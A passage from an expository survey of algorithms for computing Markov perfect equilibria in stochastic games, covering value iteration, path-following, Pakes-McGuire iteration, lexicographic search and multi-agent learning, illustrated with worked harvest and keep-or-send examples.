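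We can check agent 2's probability of sending from agent 1's payoffs. Agent 1 can keep forever and earn 4. Sending must also be worth 4, so state 2 must be worth 16/3 to agent 1. From state 2, agent 1's expected total is 7 if agent 2 keeps and 3 if agent 2 sends, so its overall expected total is 16/3 exactly when agent 2 sends with probability 5/12.

Algorithms of the time stored only the one-step payoffs Q, which machine-learning researchers call action values, and derived the strategies from them. That cannot work in this game, because a change in the payoffs can change the equilibrium without changing Q. Suppose agent 1's payoff rises by ¼ when it sends, and by ¼ when agent 2 keeps. In the new equilibrium agent 2 sends with probability ½, and state 2 is worth 5 to agent 1 instead of 16/3. Yet every action value is the same as before. For agent 1, sending is still worth ¼ + ¾ · 5 = 4, and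 agent 2's keeping is still worth 3¼ + ¾ · 5 = 7. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game of this type (two agents, two states, at most two actions, deterministic transitions, and no pure stationary equilibrium) has a counterpart with the same action values but a different equilibrium. They note that storing the state values as well might solve the problem, since these differ between the two games, but they knew of no algorithm that did so.

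Starting from estimates of 0, value iteration on the original game soon repeats the same choices every five rounds. Each round adds a stage at the beginning of the game, so reading the choices in reverse gives a plan for play:

| Stage of the cycle | Agent 1 in state 1 | Agent 2 in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | send | keep |
| 2 | keep | keep |
| 3 | keep | keep |
| 4 | keep | send |
| 5 | send | send |

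If both agents follow this plan for ever, neither can gain by deviating at any stage. Zinkevich and colleagues call such a profile a cyclic equilibrium. Play settles into a cycle, with stages 1 to 4 in state 2 and stage 5 in state 1. In each cycle, agent 1 earns 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 and agent 2 earns 1, 1, 1, 0, 3. Agent 2 gives up the move at stage 4 because agent 1 will send it back at stage 5, which earns agent 2 a reward of 3. From state 1, agent 1's total is between 5.19 and 6.82, depending on the stage, compared with 4 in the stationary equilibrium. The strategies depend on the stage as well as the state, so the profile is not an MPE.

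In games of this type, value iteration always finds a cyclic equilibrium if its selection rule picks the highest total payoff. For other games, the evidence comes from experiments. In 26 percent of random games with simultaneous moves, ten states and three actions, no selection rule reached a stationary equilibrium, while value iteration found a cyclic one in about 99 percent of cases. These were correlated equilibria, in which a mediator may coordinate the agents at each stage. It remained unknown how long the cycle can be and how many rounds it takes to find.

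### Following a path from an easy game

Homotopy methods start with a game whose equilibrium is known, change it gradually into the game of interest, and track the equilibrium along the way. The easy game may be one in which payoffs have no influence on the agents. Suppose each agent plays an action with probability proportional to e^(λQ), where Q is the one-step payoff. At λ = 0 all actions are equally likely. As λ grows, the agents put more weight on better actions, and in the limit they play an MPE. In the harvest example, the path starts at a fair coin and leads to "always take":

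| λ | Probability of restraint in either state |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.24 | 0.25 |
| 2.24 | 0.10 |
| 4.60 | 0.01 |

*Stationary equilibria in stochastic games* (Herings and Peeters, 2004) proposes a different starting point, in which each agent has a fixed belief about the others' strategies and solves the resulting MDP. The method then shifts weight from this belief to the others' actual strategies until the belief has none. It was the first method proven to reach an MPE in almost every finite discounted game. Its path has corners where an agent starts or stops using an action, so the program must either switch between systems of equations or follow a smoothed version of the path, which is slower.

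Dang, Herings and Li (2022), in *An Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Stationary Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, avoid the corners with a logarithmic penalty:

1. Choose any starting profile in which every action has positive probability.
2. Let each agent maximise (1 − t) times its payoff plus t² times a weighted sum of the logarithms of its action probabilities. The weights are the starting probabilities. At t = 1 only the logarithms count, and the starting profile is the unique solution.
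3. Lower t in small steps. At each step, estimate the next point from the direction of the path and correct it with Newton's method.
4. Stop when t is almost 0.

The logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to 0, so every action keeps some probability until the end of the path, and the path stays smooth. Dang and colleagues prove that the path ends at an MPE in every finite discounted game. The proof requires a small random change to the equations, though they never needed it in their tests. It puts no limit on the number of steps, as expected for a PPAD-complete problem. *The Logarithmic Stochastic Tracing Procedure* adds similar terms to Herings and Peeters's method and extends its guarantee from almost all games to all games. The free Python package sGameSolver also computes MPE by path-following.

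In tests on random games, the path-following method of Dang and colleagues was more than three times as fast as a version of Herings and Peeters's method. PATH, a widely used solver for systems of equations and inequalities, was usually much faster than Dang and colleagues' method when it worked, but it solved nine of ten games with two agents and only four of ten with five, while their method solved them all.

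The largest reported games with five agents had five states and eight actions per agent, and took 7.7 hours on average. The strategies in such a game consist of only 200 probabilities. The payoffs are the larger burden because each agent has 8⁵ = 32,768 of them in every state, although the test games set about 95 percent of them to zero. Games with five agents, eight states and five actions per agent took 2.8 hours on average.

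### Paths that fold back

Economists also follow a path of equilibria as a parameter of interest, such as the discount factor, varies. If the path turns back, it passes the same parameter value more than once, with a different equilibrium each time. In the harvest example, a path that starts at γ = 0.9 with "restrain in Good, take in Bad" keeps that profile as γ falls to ½. There the path turns, and as γ rises again, the probability of restraint in Good falls as 1/√(2γ). When γ is back at 0.9, this probability is √5/3, or about 0.745, which gives a second equilibrium for that γ.

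The path has a corner at γ = ½. Before the turn, the agents restrain for certain and strictly prefer to do so. After it, they are indifferent and restrain with a probability below 1. Borkovsky, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2010), in *A User's Guide to Solving Dynamic Stochastic Games Using the Homotopy Method*, compare the program to a train, which derails where the tracks turn suddenly. They smooth such corners with a device from Zangwill and Garcia. For the harvest example, this means introducing one extra number z and replacing the two conditions with

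gain from restraint = max(0, z)³, and 1 − probability of restraint = max(0, −z)³.

When z is positive, the agents strictly prefer restraint and choose it with probability 1. When z is negative, the gain from restraint is 0 and they choose it with probability below 1. The path now passes through z = 0 without a corner.

In the first application by Borkovsky and colleagues, two firms set prices, gain know-how from each sale, and sometimes forget it. Each firm has 30 possible levels of know-how, so there are 900 states. The firms are alike, so a symmetric equilibrium has one unknown value and one unknown price per state, or 1,800 unknowns in all. The equilibrium is unique if firms never forget or always forget. Borkovsky and colleagues followed the path from one case to the other and found up to nine equilibria for some settings. One run on a 1 GHz processor took an hour and 28 minutes with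 a program that skipped the zeros in the matrix of derivatives, and almost 23 hours with one that didn't.

Path-following may still miss equilibria. Borkovsky and colleagues found closed loops that are not connected to the main path, and a program can trace a loop only if it starts from an equilibrium on that loop. The harvest example also has separate paths. The path that starts at γ = 0, where the only equilibrium is "always take", leads to "always take" at γ = 0.9 and does not reach the other six equilibria.

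### Updating one state at a time

The method that economists have used most for industry models is older. Ariel Pakes and Paul McGuire published it in 1994, for models in which firms invest, enter and leave a market. It solves many small problems instead of one large system:

1. Guess each firm's value and decision in every state.
2. In one state, compute each firm's best decision, given the guessed values and the rivals' last decisions.
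3. Use these decisions to update the firms' values in that state.
4. Repeat for all states, over and over, until the values and decisions hardly change.

If the process converges, the result is an approximate MPE, but it is not guaranteed to converge. In the keep-or-send game above, the best replies cycle forever. Restarting from other guesses may help find more equilibria, but Borkovsky and colleagues cite a proof that, when a game has several, the method cannot reach some of them whatever the starting guess.

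In the harvest example, iterating best replies cannot reach the equilibrium in which both agents restrain with probability √5/3 in both states unless it starts there. If the guess is slightly off, the best reply is a pure strategy, so the next step moves away from the equilibrium. This matters less to an economist who regards unstable equilibria as implausible, but a program that cannot find them also cannot be used to count the equilibria.

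In 2001 Pakes and McGuire published a second version that simulates play and updates only the states the simulation visits. This helps in models with many firms, where the number of states is very large. The second version has the same difficulty with multiple equilibria.

### Games that move in one direction

Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning's recursive lexicographical search finds every MPE, but only in games whose states follow an order. If play can move from one state to another but never back, the second state comes later. States between which play can move back and forth belong to the same group. The search has four steps:

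1. Find all equilibria of the last group of states and choose the first one.
2. Move to the group before it. The later values are now known, so find all its equilibria and choose the first. Continue back to the opening group. The choices together form one MPE.
3. Change the choice in the opening group to its next equilibrium, which gives another MPE without recalculating anything later.
4. When the opening group has no more equilibria, change the choice in the next group, recalculate everything before it, and start again.

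The choices advance like the digits of an odometer, except that the number of values a digit can take may depend on the digits for later groups. The search finds every Markov perfect equilibrium of the game if the program can find all equilibria within each group.

Suppose a Bad stock in the harvest example never recovers. Bad is then the last group, and both agents take there and earn 10 each. In Good, taking when the other agent restrains is worth 3 + 0.9 · 10 = 12. Good has three equilibria: both agents restrain, both take, or each restrains with probability √5/3. Their values are 20, 10 and 11.49 respectively. The search is complete after this one step back from Bad to Good. In the original example the stock can recover, so Good and Bad form a single group and the method doesn't simplify the search.

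The duopoly model in *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly* does not have such an order either, because firms leave and new ones enter. Its algorithm instead uses the fact that, in equilibrium, if two identical firms would lose money by both staying, each exits or randomises between staying and leaving, and its expected payoff from that point is 0. The algorithm can assign this value without knowing what happens next, so it can treat the state like the end of a game. The paper calls the method "Fake Backward Induction".

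With two levels of technology, the algorithm first computes the value of a firm that competes with an equally advanced rival at the top level. That value is the larger of 0 and what the firm earns if both stay, so it is the only fixed point of a contraction. Each later step uses the values already found. The paper proves that the algorithm always converges, but only for the restricted model and kind of equilibrium described earlier. The algorithm computed an equilibrium of a larger example in 10.2 seconds on one processor core. The paper suggests using the solution as a starting point for path-following in richer models.

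### What learning agents reach

The methods so far require known payoffs and transition probabilities. Learning algorithms instead estimate what they need from play. Early ones, from the late 1990s on, kept a table of action values and solved a one-shot game in each visited state, so they also fail on the keep-or-send game. An agent can also ignore the others and learn as if it faced an MDP. Garrido-Merchán notes that this fails if the others are learning at the same time.

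Learning can reach an MPE if the agents' interests are sufficiently aligned. A Markov potential game has a single function, the potential, that changes by the same amount as an agent's value whenever that agent alone changes its strategy. If each agent adjusts its probabilities in small steps that raise its own value, the potential rises too, until no agent can improve much. The boats that earn 1 for choosing the same bank play such a game, since their payoffs are identical. D'Andrea and Light cite guarantees from 2022 that such independent learners converge in Markov potential games. They also cite a result that, in general games, learners converge to some equilibria if they start close enough.

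The harvest example is not a Markov potential game. To see this, start from Good with agent 1 always restraining and agent 2 restraining in Good and taking in Bad, and let the agents change strategy in turn:

| Change | Effect on that agent's total |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 switches to taking in Good and restraining in Bad | 3 − 20 = −17 |
| Agent 2 switches to always taking | 10 − 9 = +1 |
| Agent 1 switches back | 0 − 1 = −1 |
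| Agent 2 switches back | 20 − 12 = +8 |

The profile is now back to the one we started with, so a potential would have to return to its starting value, but the effects add up to −9.

For general games, D'Andrea and Light's November 2026 guarantee is for the weaker target described above, the MBCCE. Their first algorithm estimates the value of the agents' current joint behaviour and shifts each agent's action probabilities in each state so that, in the long run, no fixed action would have done better there according to those estimates. Agents also occasionally choose actions at random, less often over time, so that play keeps visiting every state. They need to see each other's actions, but not each other's payoffs or strategies.

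D'Andrea and Light also prove a converse, that for every MBCCE, some algorithm that meets both requirements approaches it. Guaranteeing anything stronger, such as an MPE, therefore requires further assumptions about the game or the algorithm.

### Which equilibrium a method finds

Even a method that is certain to reach an MPE reaches only one per run, unless it searches exhaustively or its path folds back. Which one it reaches depends on the starting point and on details of the method unrelated to the game. For example, suppose Herings and Peeters's method is applied to the harvest example, and each agent initially believes that the other restrains with probability r in both states. Restraint is then the best reply if 1.8r² > 1, or r is above about 0.745. Once both agents restrain, shifting weight from the belief to actual behaviour makes restraint even more attractive.

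| Method | Starting point | Equilibrium reached | Value from Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, highest total payoff | Estimates of 0 | Always take | 10 |
| Value iteration, highest total payoff | 1.2 for Good, 0 for Bad | Always restrain | 20 |
| Path with rising λ | Fair coin (fixed by the method) | Always take | 10 |
| Path with rising γ | γ = 0 | Always take | 10 |
| Herings and Peeters | Belief in restraint with probability 0.7 | Always take | 10 |
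| Herings and Peeters | Belief in restraint with probability 0.8 | Always restrain | 20 |

None of these runs shows that the game has seven equilibria. Dang and colleagues suggest repeating their method from random starting points, which may find several equilibria but does not show whether any are missing.

One way to avoid the problem of multiple equilibria is to prove that there is only one. Blevins and Jeong give conditions for this in their models of firms that move at random moments. In a version of their two-firm entry model, the equilibrium is unique however patient the firms are, if a rival's presence changes a firm's profit rate by less than 3.68 times the rate at which each firm gets a chance to move. Another way is to infer from data which equilibrium is being played. Blevins and Jeong found that estimators that first measure how often firms act in each state recovered the equilibrium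 that had produced the data.

Data cannot show which equilibrium agents would play after the rules change. Borkovsky and colleagues point out that a policy experiment in a game with several equilibria can at best give a range of outcomes, and only if the economist knows enough of the equilibria. Suppose a fishing authority in the harvest example fines each agent 0.5 every time it takes. "Always take" and "always restrain" both remain equilibria. Under "always take", the fine cuts each agent's total from 10 to 5 without saving any fish. Under "always restrain", nobody pays the fine, so it changes nothing. A fine above 1 would eliminate "always take" as an equilibrium.
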